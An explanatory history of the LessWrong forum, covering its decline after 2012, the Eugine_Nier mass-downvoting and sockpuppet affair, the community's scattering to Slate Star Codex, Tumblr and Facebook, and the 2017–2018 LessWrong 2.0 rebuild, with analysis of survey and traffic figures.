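# The rationalist diaspora: how LessWrong's community scattered after 2013 and how the site was revived

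## Why did LessWrong decline between 2013 and 2016?

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about human reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in November 2006. According to Deku-shrub's *History of Less Wrong*, a page on the site's wiki, the reasoning of people on Yudkowsky's earlier mailing list had exasperated him, and he wanted to teach the thinking skills he believed AI-safety research required. In early 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts. His essays became the Sequences, a very long course of reading that regulars expected newcomers to know.

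The site ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code, which the company Trike Apps maintained. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma was the sum of those votes. The number of downvotes a user could cast depended on how much karma they had earned. Users posted finished essays in Main, slighter ones in Discussion, and whatever seemed too small for either in open threads.

Several of LessWrong's most active writers went to work for one of two organisations closely tied to the site. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, does research on AI safety. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took that name in 2012, runs workshops on reasoning.

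People date the decline differently, partly because they measure different things. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017*, which draws on records of 52.2 million pageviews, puts its start in early 2012. A separate count shows the number of posts in Discussion falling from 2011. The average score per post stayed roughly steady, so better posts did not make up for the smaller number. *A Brief History of LessWrong* places the decline in 2015 and 2016, while *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), by an analyst for the team that later rebuilt the site, places it between 2015 and 2017. Activity probably declined slowly from about 2012, then faster from around 2015.

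### The rival explanations

Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, gave the most favorable explanation in *LessWrong 2.0* (2015), a post that predates the rebuilt site of the same name. He called LessWrong a "booster rocket" that had lifted MIRI and could now drop away. MIRI had steady funding and all the publicity it wanted, so Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing to win supporters. Graves expected ordinary readers to outgrow the site too, because people have to stop reading about self-improvement at some point.

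He also had a second explanation, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the site had done its job well. By about 2012, he thought, members had said most of what they had to say about rationality, and nobody knew what came next. Writers could not tell whether a subject such as effective altruism (the movement to do good using evidence and calculation) belonged on LessWrong, or in which section. So they posted less, fewer people visited, and writers had even less reason to post. The causes that recruited members from the site also contributed little writing to it.

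Deku-shrub gives much the same account of the people who left. Many core members stopped posting around 2013 because the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area had grown, CFAR was developing its techniques mostly offline, and prominent writers wanted blogs where they didn't have to ask whether a topic was in bounds. An older version of that page dates Yudkowsky's withdrawal to between June and October 2013 and attributes it to research, whereas the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, attributes it to fan fiction. Both may be true, though he had been publishing his Harry Potter novel since February 2010, when LessWrong was still growing.

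Graves's enquiries do not fit well with the rocket comparison. He had contacted many of the prominent writers who had left, and everyone who replied was unhappy that the site had faded and interested in returning if the others did too. People who think a job is finished do not usually want to resume it, so these writers seem more likely to have left because others were leaving.

Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain and was one of its best-known authors, put more of the blame on the site itself. In a Reddit comment of August 2017 he gave seven reasons:

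1. Yudkowsky's interests were scattered, but he made decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about them, the site read like a bulletin board of unrelated hobbies.
2. Yudkowsky also kept to a narrow line between the dull and the cranky. Most others fell off it on one side or the other, and somebody complained either way.
3. His subjects attract cranks. Enough bad writing on them piled up that people grew embarrassed to appear beside it.
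4. The community drifted into self-parody, as some members, probably very young ones, strung its jargon together.
5. Its members ranged from accomplished engineers to clever, lonely teenagers, and not much writing suits both.
6. The norm against politics was vague and nobody enforced it well, so newcomers from left and right used the site for their crusades. A user named Eugine_Nier turned the karma system against his opponents, and the moderators lacked the means to stop him.
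7. Nobody could say clearly what separated Main from Discussion. Nervous writers put everything in Discussion, where posts were not supposed to matter much.

This account comes from someone who had started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, four years earlier, and it explains well why a writer with a reputation might not want to share a page with strangers. Oliver Habryka, the programmer who led the rebuilding of LessWrong, disputed part of it in September 2017. He argued that beginners in any intellectual community produce naive and grandiose writing, much as undergraduates do in physics departments. He thought the problem was that LessWrong had no filter, so everyone had to read the beginners' essays.

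Habryka thought LessWrong declined because nobody had the motivation, the mandate and the resources to maintain it. He suggested asking instead why it should have succeeded, since any online platform decays when no one is in charge of repairs. Responsibility was diffuse, and people waited for vague future projects. He admitted that he had put off his own work for months, hoping that Arbital, another planned website, would solve the problem. A user commenting on Graves's notice *Downvotes temporarily disabled* (2016) likewise complained that nobody with a stake in the site had access to its database.

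Other members blamed the way readers treated writers. One said he had finished a draft, thought of so many possible criticisms within the hour that he lost heart, and never opened it again. Another said his votes for the month were all positive because he had stopped posting anything controversial. Some members replied that such writers were thin-skinned, and others defended the downvote as a way to hide bad material, regardless of the author's feelings.

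Politics made the hostility worse. A commenter on Graves's post recalled that members used to argue enthusiastically on the site about feminism, neoreaction (an anti-democratic right-wing movement) and other favourite topics. According to the commenter, Eugine_Nier then began downvoting everyone who disagreed with him, and each political debate turned into a debate about downvoting.

### The Eugine_Nier affair

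A user called Jiro asked Trike Apps to find out who was downvoting him. A developer there found that one account, Eugine_Nier, had downvoted over half of Jiro's comments, hundreds in all, while the next-heaviest downvoter had cast 15 votes. On 6 June 2014 the developer reported this to Kaj Sotala, the moderator who had commented most recently. Sotala published the message with the names removed, in *Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?* (2014), and asked users what he should do. He doubted that he had the authority to decide. Someone had once given the ten users with the most karma moderator powers so that they could delete spam, and nobody had discussed a wider role for them.

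He also asked for reports on other people who had complained. Eugine_Nier was by far the biggest downvoter of six more users, and the discussion revealed an eighth target, Ander. In one case, the account had cast 26 times as many downvotes as the next-biggest downvoter. A different account had a balance of 1,625 downvotes against a user named MugaSofer. Sotala gave that account's owner only a warning, since he knew of no other targets and MugaSofer did not want bans. The owner apologised. Any user with a grudge and enough points could abuse the karma system in this way.

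Karma was easy to earn. Some members suspected that Eugine_Nier had built up his by copying famous quotations into the monthly quotation threads, but the writer Gwern found that only 20 of the account's 108 highest-scoring comments came from there. Most of the karma that allowed his downvotes came from ordinary comments that other people had liked.

Mass downvoting did more than lower its targets' karma. One target, who used his share of positive votes to check his own reasoning, gave a hypothetical example of how it distorted that measure. A user with 1,600 comments, 2,400 upvotes and 400 downvotes has 86% positive votes. If one person downvotes every comment, the share falls to 55%. If the administrators then add 1,600 upvotes to compensate, the user's total karma is restored, but the share rises only to about 66%. Another target came to find even opening the site unpleasant, and visited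 and posted less.

Sotala wrote to Eugine_Nier twice. Sotala reported that the account's owner admitted to "weeding" users who did not show enough rationality, and defended this by saying that the karma system was failing to keep out weak material. Sotala banned the account permanently on 3 July 2014.

Several members objected that Eugine_Nier had broken no specific rule and that no administrator had ever warned him. Sotala had already argued in his announcement that the site's deletion policy covered harassment of individual users and that, although it did not mention votes, "harassment by downvoting is still harassment". He added that Eugine_Nier had kept quiet through several public discussions of the problem, which suggested that he knew he was breaking the community's norms. Critics replied that the policy's example was insulting comments and its remedy was deletion, and that neither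 fit the case. When another user asked whether voting against a person was now an offence, Sotala suggested that voters ask themselves whether they would still downvote a comment if they did not know who had written it.

The critics were right about the text of the rules. Sotala's stronger arguments were that a forum is not a court and that most of those who answered his request for guidance had left the decision to him. It is harder to answer the practical objection that the ban stopped Eugine_Nier from writing posts, which a fair number of members valued, but not from voting, because the software still let banned accounts vote. His targets reported new downvotes in the following days. Sotala was only able to add a note that banned users could no longer vote on 24 July, three weeks later.

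By December 2014 several users had noticed that a newcomer, Azathoth123, sounded like Eugine_Nier, who had been banned. Dahlen said so publicly in *PSA: Eugine_Nier evading ban?* (2014). Viliam Bur, by then a moderator, replied that his only tool was a "Ban user" button, and that asking the administrators for evidence meant waiting "literally forever". After Azathoth123 was gone, other accounts appeared. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* records that VoiceOfRa was banned on 23 December 2015 for retributive downvoting, and the moderators attributed The_Lion, The_Lion2 and Old_Gold to Eugine_Nier as well.

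These later accounts were sockpuppets controlled by one person. Downvoting required karma but upvoting did not, so new accounts could upvote their owner's comments and each other's until they had earned the right to downvote. Members first noticed unremarkable comments receiving half a dozen upvotes at a time. By August 2016, downvotes were arriving in blocks too. In *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin?*, Dentin (2016) described four comments in one thread that each stood at −10, apparently because they were in a discussion with Elo, a user whom Eugine_Nier disliked. Dentin had taken years to build up a small amount of karma, and he gave even odds that he would stop visiting except to read the archive. NancyLebovitz, a moderator, replied that one person had nearly wrecked the site. Another member, Dagon, thought the attacks had contributed to the decline but were not its only cause.

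Graves disabled downvoting for all users on 1 December 2016. Users replying to his notice asked why he did not raise the karma needed to downvote, which was then 10. He answered that nobody knew which accounts were Eugine_Nier's, so even with a threshold of 1,000, twenty of them might still be able to downvote.

### Which causes fit the dates

If pageviews began falling in early 2012, the well-known departures came too late to have started the decline. Slate Star Codex opened in February 2013, and Yudkowsky withdrew later that year. Graves's second explanation, that the subject had run dry by about 2012, fits the timing. So does the pull of new organisations, because CFAR was already taking shape in 2011. *Wikipedia pageviews* points out that LessWrong's traffic peaked at roughly the same time as Wikipedia's, and that people have blamed Facebook for LessWrong's losses. If both sites lost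 readers together, some of the loss had causes outside the rationalist community. But two peaks close together are weak evidence. Pageviews also measure only readership, and readers may leave for different reasons than writers do.

Eugine_Nier's downvoting began before the ban, so the date of the ban cannot show whether the downvoting started the decline. Users had complained of mass downvoting since at least January 2012, although nobody established who was responsible for the earliest incidents. Such attacks may have driven off some commenters before any well-known writer left. But the eight confirmed targets do not include Yudkowsky or Alexander, and accounts of why leading writers left in 2013 give other reasons, which suggests that the downvoting was not the origin of the decline. Even Daenerys, a target who had largely stopped posting, said when she heard of the ban that she would probably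 not return, because she preferred the friendlier tone of Facebook.

Alexander's first three reasons also do not easily explain the timing of the decline. Yudkowsky had written much of the Sequences for Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong opened, so other people were already trying to write like him while the site was growing. Their failures might have mattered more once he had stopped commenting and no longer kept the community together, but in that case their greater effect was a consequence of his leaving.

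Neglect better explains why the decline lasted so long than why it began, because the code had been just as awkward when the site was thriving. But once the decline began, nobody was in a position to respond. Trike Apps identified Eugine_Nier's abuse in June 2014, yet two and a half years later Graves's only remedy was to disable downvoting for everyone. By then the damage mainly affected people who might have come back. In 2017 one member, discussing the plans for a new site, said he was less willing to write a post when he remembered that one man's sockpuppets could take over the discussion beneath it.

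## Where did LessWrong's writers and readers go?

The best evidence comes from surveys that LessWrong's members ran. Scott Alexander started them in 2009, when 166 people replied. Turnout was 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013 and 1,503 in 2014. By then LessWrong's pageviews had been falling for nearly three years, yet Alexander wrote in *2014 Survey Results* that he saw no good evidence of a shrinking population. The 2014 survey was open for 27 days and the previous one for 40, which could explain the drop in responses. Pageviews can fall without a similar fall in survey responses because visitors from search engines add to pageviews but probably won't fill in a very long questionnaire.

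Nobody ran a survey in 2015. In 2016 two other members, Elo and ingres, took over. In *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), Elo wrote that they wanted a glimpse of the "size and shape" of the diaspora, the members' name for the community that had spread beyond the site. Elo asked readers to pass the survey on to friends less connected to LessWrong. 3,083 people responded, twice as many as in 2014, and ingres thought the number fitted the idea that the community had moved rather than shrunk.

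The number is poor evidence of growth. Alexander, the blogger Ozy Brennan (then writing as Ozy Frantz) and others had advertised the survey on their own blogs, so it reached people whom earlier surveys had missed. Alexander's separate *SSC Survey* (2014) had covered Slate Star Codex readers who had not taken the LessWrong one, but the 2016 total included such readers. Respondents also chose whether to take part, so nobody knows what share of the community they made up.

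Ingres explained a year later in *HOWTO* (2017) that the 3,083 included people who gave up partway, and that only a little over 1,600 finished. Alexander had used Google Forms, which normally records a response only when someone submits it. If his survey worked that way, completed responses rose from 1,503 to about 1,600, despite much wider advertising.

The collapse in survey responses that followed is also a poor measure of the community's size. Only about 300 people completed the *2017 LessWrong Survey* (2017), which Ingres presented as a survey about the plans for a new site. He took most of the blame for the low turnout. The questionnaire was too long, Alexander did not link to it, and the software showed many visitors a false warning that it could not save their answers.

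Ingres had also dropped the word "diaspora" from the survey's title. He asked people in a chatroom for Slate Star Codex readers why they had not taken part, and some who had read the Sequences said the survey wasn't about them because they had no connection with LessWrong. So by 2017, some people who knew Yudkowsky's essays and spent time with others who knew them did not consider themselves part of LessWrong.

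Turnout stayed low afterwards, at 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. *2022 Survey Results* reports that nearly half of the 2022 respondents had also taken the survey of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. In 2025, 5,975 people took that blog's survey (*ACX Survey Results 2025*, 2025).

### What people answered in 2016

In the 2016 survey, 84.6% of those who answered had not commented on LessWrong in the past year. Ingres called this a damning portrait of the site, but 54% of respondents had never registered an account, up from 35% in 2014. Only 668 had ever written a comment or a post. Nearly half of them (312) had commented in the past year, though only 24 people commented more than once a week.

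Another question asked where people were active, and they could tick as many communities as they liked. These are some of the answers from the 1,950 people who responded to it:

| Community | Active members | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 10% |
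| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 9% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 8% |
| Rationalist Twitter | 59 | 3% |

The percentages ingres published are lower because he divided by all 3,070 respondents left after he removed 13 responses. For Slate Star Codex, that gives 832 / 3,070, or 27%. This method treats the 1,120 people who skipped the question as if they had answered no. Many had probably abandoned the survey before they reached it. Among people who answered, the share is 832 / 1,950, or 43%.

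The gap in readership was wider. About 64% of respondents regularly read Slate Star Codex, compared with 13% for LessWrong. Brennan's blog Thing of Things (21%), Yudkowsky's Facebook page (19%) and The Unit of Caring, an anonymous Tumblr (16%), also had more regular readers than LessWrong. Ingres had put a decoy blog on the list to catch people who claimed to read everything, and only two respondents said they read it regularly.

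Respondents were honest about what they read, but a survey advertised on Slate Star Codex will attract many of that blog's readers, and the same goes for Brennan's blog. The ranking is believable because Alexander's lead is so large, but the exact shares may not hold for the whole community.

Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel had brought 26% of respondents to LessWrong. Links from elsewhere and recommendations from friends had each brought 13%, and Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, had brought 12%. In 2014 only 40 people, under 3%, had named the blog. Even allowing for who took the survey, the blog seems to have begun sending readers to LessWrong, though Alexander himself had left the site.

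Ingres also asked what had been wrong with LessWrong at its peak, but forgot to ask what had been good about it. He sorted the written answers himself. The most common complaint about the site's ideas was narrow scholarship (20 people), followed by arrogance (16). The most common complaints about the community were that it was unwelcoming and that it was too theoretical (12 each). These numbers are very small, and ingres warned that his own politics might have affected the sorting.

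Many more people answered the multiple-choice questions about a possible successor. About 78% wanted more testing of ideas against data, and 71% wanted more attention to outside sources. On AI, 31% wanted less, 13% wanted more, and the rest were happy with the existing amount.

When asked whether they would rejoin LessWrong, 668 people replied that they had never left, although only 353 called themselves active there. Ingres suspected they meant the community rather than the site. Of the other 978, 57% said they would return, 21% would do so on certain conditions, and 22% would not. The conditions were mostly about content, as people wanted a reason to visit. Saying yes to a question like this is easy, but there was clearly some goodwill left.

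### Slate Star Codex

In June 2015 a member posted *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*, a complaint about how scattered the community's writing had become. One commenter noticed that people had left for blogs, Tumblrs and Facebook pages they controlled, rather than for another group blog. On their own pages they faced no downvotes or comparison with neighbouring posts, and they could block anyone they found exhausting.

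Alexander was the only author of Slate Star Codex and could write there about politics, medicine or anything else. Anyone could comment, and nobody could vote on the comments. One member who had stopped posting controversial opinions on LessWrong was much more likely to post them on Slate Star Codex because it had no voting, and guessed that this also explained the huge number of comments. Instead of votes, Alexander relied on a rule that a comment had to be at least two of true, kind and necessary.

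One of Scott Alexander's best-known political essays from this period, *I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup*, argues that people who pride themselves on tolerance often reserve their hostility for a nearby rival group. In *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist blogging, Sheon Han thinks its political insights were familiar but readers had stopped noticing them, and that Alexander's style made them visible again. Han also credits him with a fresh use of the "epistemic status", a note at the top of a post on how far to trust it. By mid-2015, according to the administrator of the EA Forum, Alexander's articles were getting thousands of shares, and the *New Statesman* was republishing his work.

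Alexander's blog differed from the Sequences. A commenter who loved it was still surprised that people treated it as a rationalist hub, because Alexander applied careful reasoning to whatever interested him but seldom wrote about reasoning itself. Attentive readers could pick up his methods, but he didn't teach them as a course. That probably helped the blog reach people who would never have started on the Sequences.

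The June 2015 complaint came from someone living in a rationalist group house in Berkeley, where the housemates had been worrying about Slate Star Codex. The blog was drawing readers away from LessWrong, where newcomers could write their own posts, but it only let them comment under Alexander's. The resident suggested, among other things, that Alexander open his blog to other people's posts.

Alicorn, who had written for LessWrong in its early years, replied that this meant asking Alexander to give up a private resource for the public good, when he still had a LessWrong account if he wanted to write on a group blog. This answers the suggestion but leaves the complaint unresolved, because anyone could start a blog, but a new blog has no readers, whereas LessWrong put a stranger's first post in front of its regulars. But those regulars had a reputation for criticizing first posts harshly, so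 newcomers may have lost less than the complaint implies.

### Tumblr

On Tumblr, users answer a post by reblogging it, which copies it to their own page with their comment underneath. Their followers see the whole exchange and can reblog it in turn. An argument can split into several versions, each with a different audience, and no page holds all of them. One LessWrong member thought people on Tumblr worried more about how they would look because their replies went to their own followers.

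Others found Tumblr more relaxing. A user of both sites said that criticism stung less there because everyone understood Tumblr as a place to try out ideas, while LessWrong felt like a place for finished ones. Alicorn said that Alexander kept a Tumblr as well as his blog so that he could dash off posts without worrying as much about their quality.

Alicorn didn't think she had moved from LessWrong to Tumblr. She had run out of things to post that suited LessWrong around the end of 2010, and joined Tumblr two years later because her sister persuaded her to. Most of what she posted there was not about rationality. She couldn't think of many prominent rationalists on Tumblr who had posted heavily on LessWrong. She wrote that they were largely different people, who had become interested when Tumblr was a good way to spend time with rationalists.

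If she was right, the 350 people who named Tumblr in 2016 were not mainly LessWrong writers who had moved there, and the diaspora was attracting new people on its own. A user named yxoque kept a "masterlist" of rationalist Tumblrs to help newcomers find them, though the person who hosted the list warned that there was a lot of noise.

Much of the activity on Tumblr was social. The Alignment Forum's *rationalist movement*, a community wiki page last properly edited in 2017, mentions a Tumblr devoted to rationalists' remarks taken out of context. It also quotes Alexander's 2016 attempt to define the community, in which he described people who had met through LessWrong and now befriended, worked with and dated one another. He joked that what united them was the belief that Yudkowsky was "the rightful caliph", then answered seriously that they were a tribe, which had gathered around a flag and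 developed a culture. Tumblr suited a tribe well because people could belong there without writing about rationality.

Some hostile readers also posted on Tumblr. The best known was su3su2u1, who criticised MIRI's research and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, su3su2u1 admitted in February 2016 to using several other pseudonyms and lying about personal details under them. Alexander wrote on his Tumblr that he was the reason for the admission, and su3su2u1 soon deleted the account.

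The lies gave people reason to distrust anything that rested on su3su2u1's word, but they did not affect whether the criticisms of a novel's physics were correct. Deleting the account did more damage to the discussion, because it removed the original posts from Tumblr and left only the copies that other people had reblogged.

### Facebook and the personal blogs

Yudkowsky did most of his casual writing on Facebook by 2016. More survey respondents regularly read his page (325) than LessWrong (239), and the discussion under his posts could be very good. But Facebook mainly shows new posts, has no index of old ones, and has weak search, so a good thread was hard to find or link to a few months later. Deku-shrub pointed readers to lists of the community's blogs, Twitter accounts and Tumblrs, but noted that nobody had made a full list for Facebook. For that site, Deku-shrub linked to Yudkowsky's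 page.

Most people used Facebook to talk to friends. Alicorn thought many rationalists now knew enough others that they could discuss an idea with their Facebook friends or whoever was in the living room, and no longer felt the urge to post it for strangers. These conversations were also part of the diaspora, but outsiders could not read them. The surveys fit Alicorn's account, since about a fifth of respondents in both 2014 and 2016 had other members of the community in their everyday lives, even as activity on the site fell.

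The personal blogs were easier to read and more specialised:

- Brennan's Thing of Things covered gender, mental health, effective altruism and the community itself.
- Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, wrote Minding Our Way. It was the nearest thing to the old LessWrong, with one or two essays a week, arranged in series, on motivation and how to work without guilt.
- Brienne Yudkowsky's Agenty Duck was about practical rationality, especially how to notice what one's own mind is doing.
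- Luke Muehlhauser, who had been one of LessWrong's leading writers after Alexander, used his blog for notes on his reading and research.
- Katja Grace wrote for AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2016), in *Metasurvey*, described a survey asking AI researchers when machines would be able to build a Lego kit from the instructions or work as surgeons.

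A reputation on LessWrong did not guarantee an audience elsewhere. Nearly half of the respondents to the 2016 survey had never heard of Muehlhauser's blog, and only 3% read it regularly. More than half had never heard of Soares's or Brienne Yudkowsky's. Alexander's success was an exception, and most writers who left LessWrong's large shared readership attracted only a small one of their own.

Han began reading these blogs in 2015 and fondly remembers long, odd and often exciting posts by people who had no institution behind them but published "as if tenure depended on it". He later grew tired of them because bloggers cited one another and the same few books, fans copied Alexander's mannerisms, and nobody edited anything or stopped people from explaining Bayes' theorem yet again. He is probably right that the blogs grew stale, but the community's scattering can't be the only cause, since Alexander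 had complained of the same self-parody on LessWrong itself.

Readers had the more practical problem of finding the new posts. One, who had followed the community since before LessWrong existed, wrote in the 2015 discussion that he wanted to read what people were posting elsewhere but had no time for the socialising needed to find it. He said the diaspora "makes me feel left behind". Another member replied that in March he had started a newsletter, the LessWrong Digest, to collect the best posts from the blogs. It had lapsed after a few weeks and had not yet covered Tumblr.

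## How was LessWrong revived, and did the revival work?

By the time Graves posted *LessWrong 2.0* in December 2015, MIRI and Trike Apps had told him they were willing to fund changes to the site, and he had found a programmer to make them. But he wasn't sure LessWrong was worth repairing. Members could restore it as a place to share the community's news, teach newcomers and organise meetups, or close it to new posts and comments and keep it as an archive.

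Graves strongly favoured archiving the site. He thought Reddit was already better than LessWrong for sharing links, a wiki for explaining concepts, and mailing lists for meetups. When he checked, LessWrong's list of the five meetups nearest to him in Austin, Texas, included one in Brussels. Old links still brought newcomers to the site, which Alexander had described as abandoned and haunted by "unquiet spirits". Graves thought it was better to say openly that the site was abandoned than to let newcomers judge rationalists by whoever still posted there.

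One reader replied that he liked having everything in one place and probably wouldn't bother to follow several replacements. Another doubted that any redesign would help without a charismatic writer.

### Salamon's case for a single conversation

In November 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, made the case for repair. Her argument had six steps:

1. Humanity faces a deadly puzzle and needs exceptionally good thinking to survive it.
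2. The rationalists and effective altruists are few, but their record suggests they can help.
3. The puzzle covers technical AI safety, the state of the world around it and the skill of thinking itself. To make progress on all that, people have to build on each other's work.
4. To do so they need a single conversation, in which they share terms, reply to one another, and either answer an objection or take it into account.
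5. That conversation needs a body of writing that everyone can assume the others have read, and a place where a well-received post reliably gets a response.
6. LessWrong used to provide both, and in 2016 nothing did.

Salamon also explained that the problem would not fix itself because everyone benefits from a shared conversation, but each writer gets little of the benefit from their own posts, so writers acting in their own interest will contribute too little. She asked them to treat posting on LessWrong as a civic duty, and promised to post more herself. She preferred it to the EA Forum because people could discuss almost anything there and link easily to the Sequences. She admitted that she couldn't fully explain what had changed her mind, and told readers to be somewhat suspicious for that reason.

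The weakest step in Salamon's argument is from the need for a shared conversation to the need for a single website. Scientists build on each other's work across hundreds of journals, so a common literature and a habit of answering criticism may matter more than publishing in one place. But the diaspora had no equivalent of journals, so Salamon was right that something was missing, even if a single site was not the only possible remedy.

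Her critics pointed out that good writers like to control their own space. One commenter warned that cross-posting, an apparent compromise, could hurt a small blog. A search engine might rank LessWrong's copy above the original, and readers who expected everything good to appear on LessWrong would have no reason to visit the blog. Another blogger, who wrote about basketball statistics and Pokémon as well as rationality, thought much of his work wouldn't suit the site.

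Others thought the reformers were working on the wrong problem, as in a July 2017 post titled "LessWrong Is Not about Forum Software, LessWrong Is about Posts". New software wouldn't produce essays by itself, but the old software did make the site hard to fix. One experienced web developer had tried to add a page that let administrators see who had voted on a comment, which would have been very useful against Eugine_Nier. He gave up after four to six hours because he still didn't understand enough of the code and expected even a trivial first contribution to take another ten to fifteen hours.

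### Arbital and other attempts

Yudkowsky had meanwhile been designing a more ambitious site, Arbital. Andreev turned the idea down in 2014, then agreed in January 2015 to build it (Andreev, 2018, *Arbital postmortem*). Arbital was supposed to begin as a better Wikipedia. Each page would explain one concept and list its prerequisites, and the software would arrange pages into a course for each reader. Debate, notifications, ratings and karma would be added later. Yudkowsky's description of the project was 55 pages long.

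The Arbital team spent most of 2015 building features for one serious user, Yudkowsky. In 2016 they turned to mathematics because they thought a site about AI safety alone would not win wide respect. Many people wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but very few would write them for free. At its height, the site had about a dozen regular contributors and between 50 and 200 readers a day. The company raised $300,000 in August 2016, then switched to online debate, with pages where readers could attach probabilities to claims.

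Andreev burned out in early 2017 and returned convinced that most rationalists would not work to improve online debate. His two colleagues, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, still wanted to continue with the debate site, and they left. Working alone, he tried to build a blogging platform for mathematicians, burned out again, and gave up at the end of the year. In 2025 the LessWrong team imported Arbital's pages into their own site.

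The project also delayed LessWrong's repair, because some people, including Habryka, waited for Arbital. "Arbital will solve that too" had become a running joke. Andreev thought the debate site might have become the new LessWrong if his colleagues had continued with it.

Technical researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had their own site, where they could talk without a general audience. It was called the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Andreev later thought he should have tried to move it to Arbital, because the forum's users were easy to reach. The LessWrong team eventually replaced the forum with the AI Alignment Forum, which runs on LessWrong's code.

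Raymond Arnold, who later joined that team, worked on the offline community. His Project Hufflepuff, named after the hard-working house in Harry Potter, encouraged rationalists to do more of the dull work that keeps a community going.

### How LessWrong 2.0 was meant to work

Habryka began full-time work on a new site in 2017. Ben Pace ran the project with him, Arnold programmed part-time, and MIRI let Graves provide part-time support and oversight. Rogstad helped with the architecture and donated $10,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, gave $80,000. These grants let a few people maintain the site as their job, whereas Salamon had appealed to civic duty.

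The team replaced the Reddit code entirely. In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, they wrote that almost every developer who tried to contribute to the old code had given up. But they did not think bad software was the main problem with online discussion, and Habryka's September 2017 plan described three bottlenecks that were partly cultural.

The biggest was common knowledge. Habryka compared the community to a physics profession with no journals and a single textbook about ten years old. People had good ideas on Facebook, forgot them, and could not build on them. He wanted the best new writing to join the Sequences as required reading, and good criticism to replace parts of them. So the new site would present long works in order, with readers' comments attached, and editors would feature about three posts a week. Interviews with the old site's top contributors had shown that most spent at least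 three months reading the Sequences and the discussions below them before doing much else.

To separate good posts from weak ones, the new site would first show a post only on its author's page, which worked like a personal blog. A moderator or a user with enough karma could then promote it to the front page. This let beginners write naive essays without other people having to read them. Bloggers could also have their posts copied to LessWrong automatically.

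Moderation was the third bottleneck. New tools would let moderators see who had voted, check an account's IP address, and cancel a user's past and future votes. A larger group of trusted users, the "Sunshine Regiment", would be able to pause heated threads. The team also planned to let trusted authors moderate the comments on their own posts, which would give them some of the control that had attracted them to personal blogs.

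### The voting rule

Habryka also changed how votes worked. On the old site every vote counted equally. Under his first rule, a vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma:

weight = log₅(karma)

A user with 25 karma (5²) cast votes worth 2 points, and a user with 625 karma (5⁴) cast votes worth 4. Each extra point of weight required five times as much karma, so veterans had more influence than newcomers, but not hundreds of times more.

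This made new sockpuppets less useful. Taken literally, the formula gives an account with 1 karma a weight of zero, because log₅(1) = 0. Eugine_Nier's new accounts would therefore have needed upvotes from real readers before they could boost each other. Even then, four accounts with 5 karma each would together have had only as much voting weight as one veteran with 625.

But the rule also gave more total weight to anyone who could spread karma over many accounts. One account with 625 karma has a weight of 4, while 25 accounts with 25 karma each have a combined weight of 50. The logarithm made sockpuppets harder to start, but moderators still had to find the users who patiently built up karma on them.

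Habryka was also experimenting with "eigenkarma", a system modelled on Google's original method for ranking web pages. A user's votes would count for more if trusted users had upvoted that user, and those users would have earned their trust in the same way. One critic said that groups could game this by colluding, which communities are very good at. Another proposed starting the calculation from a few accounts that the administrators had named as trustworthy. That would stop a ring of fake accounts from making one another trusted, but it would also make the choice of starting accounts very important.

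A different complaint was that karma measured how much people wrote rather than how well. A beta tester suggested this formula:

K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

Here U and D are a user's upvotes and downvotes, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is how often people have read them. Someone who wrote ten times as much at the same quality would have only about twice the karma (10^0.3 ≈ 2). Another tester replied that rewarding quantity was useful because it meant a banned user had to do a lot of work to build up a replacement account.

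### The beta and the vote

The team opened the new site for public testing at a temporary address on 20 September 2017. In *LW 2.0 open beta starts 9/20*, they promised a vote among users who already had more than 1,000 karma. If those users rejected the new site, the team would probably turn LessWrong into an archive, as Graves had once preferred.

The beta lasted longer than planned, and the vote took place in March 2018. One voter, commenting on *Leaving beta*, wanted the team to fix the comment editor before moving, and objected that the ballot had no "migrate later" option. According to the *LW migration announcement*, 102 people voted to move and 15 voted for the archive, which the team reported as 87% in favour. Only 31% of the 376 eligible people voted, so those in favour of moving were 27% of the electorate. The result gave the team permission to proceed, but it is little evidence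 of what the veterans who had already lost interest thought.

The team scheduled the move to the main address for 22 March. They kept the old posts, comments, links and karma, so the new site started with nine years of writing and readers who already knew it.

### Did people come back?

Activity on the site rose after the revival. The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. Its November 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, put activity at four to five times the 2017 level on almost all measures, and about twice the old site's peak. It put the gain at about 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments.

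These figures come from people who were asking for donations, and they don't fit easily with another of their estimates. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka put activity in 2016 at about 25% of the old peak. If 2017 was similar, fourfold to fivefold growth would bring the site back to its peak or slightly above it, not to twice that level. The estimates may use different starting points, since the new site opened during 2017, and different measures. It is safer to conclude that LessWrong recovered its old level of activity and probably passed it.

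Traffic figures also suggest that the revival worked. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* gives the old site's total pageviews, which average about 6.6 million a year. The team counted 22 million in 2025, more than three times as many. The comparison is rough because the old average includes the site's worst years and the two counts may treat automated visitors differently.

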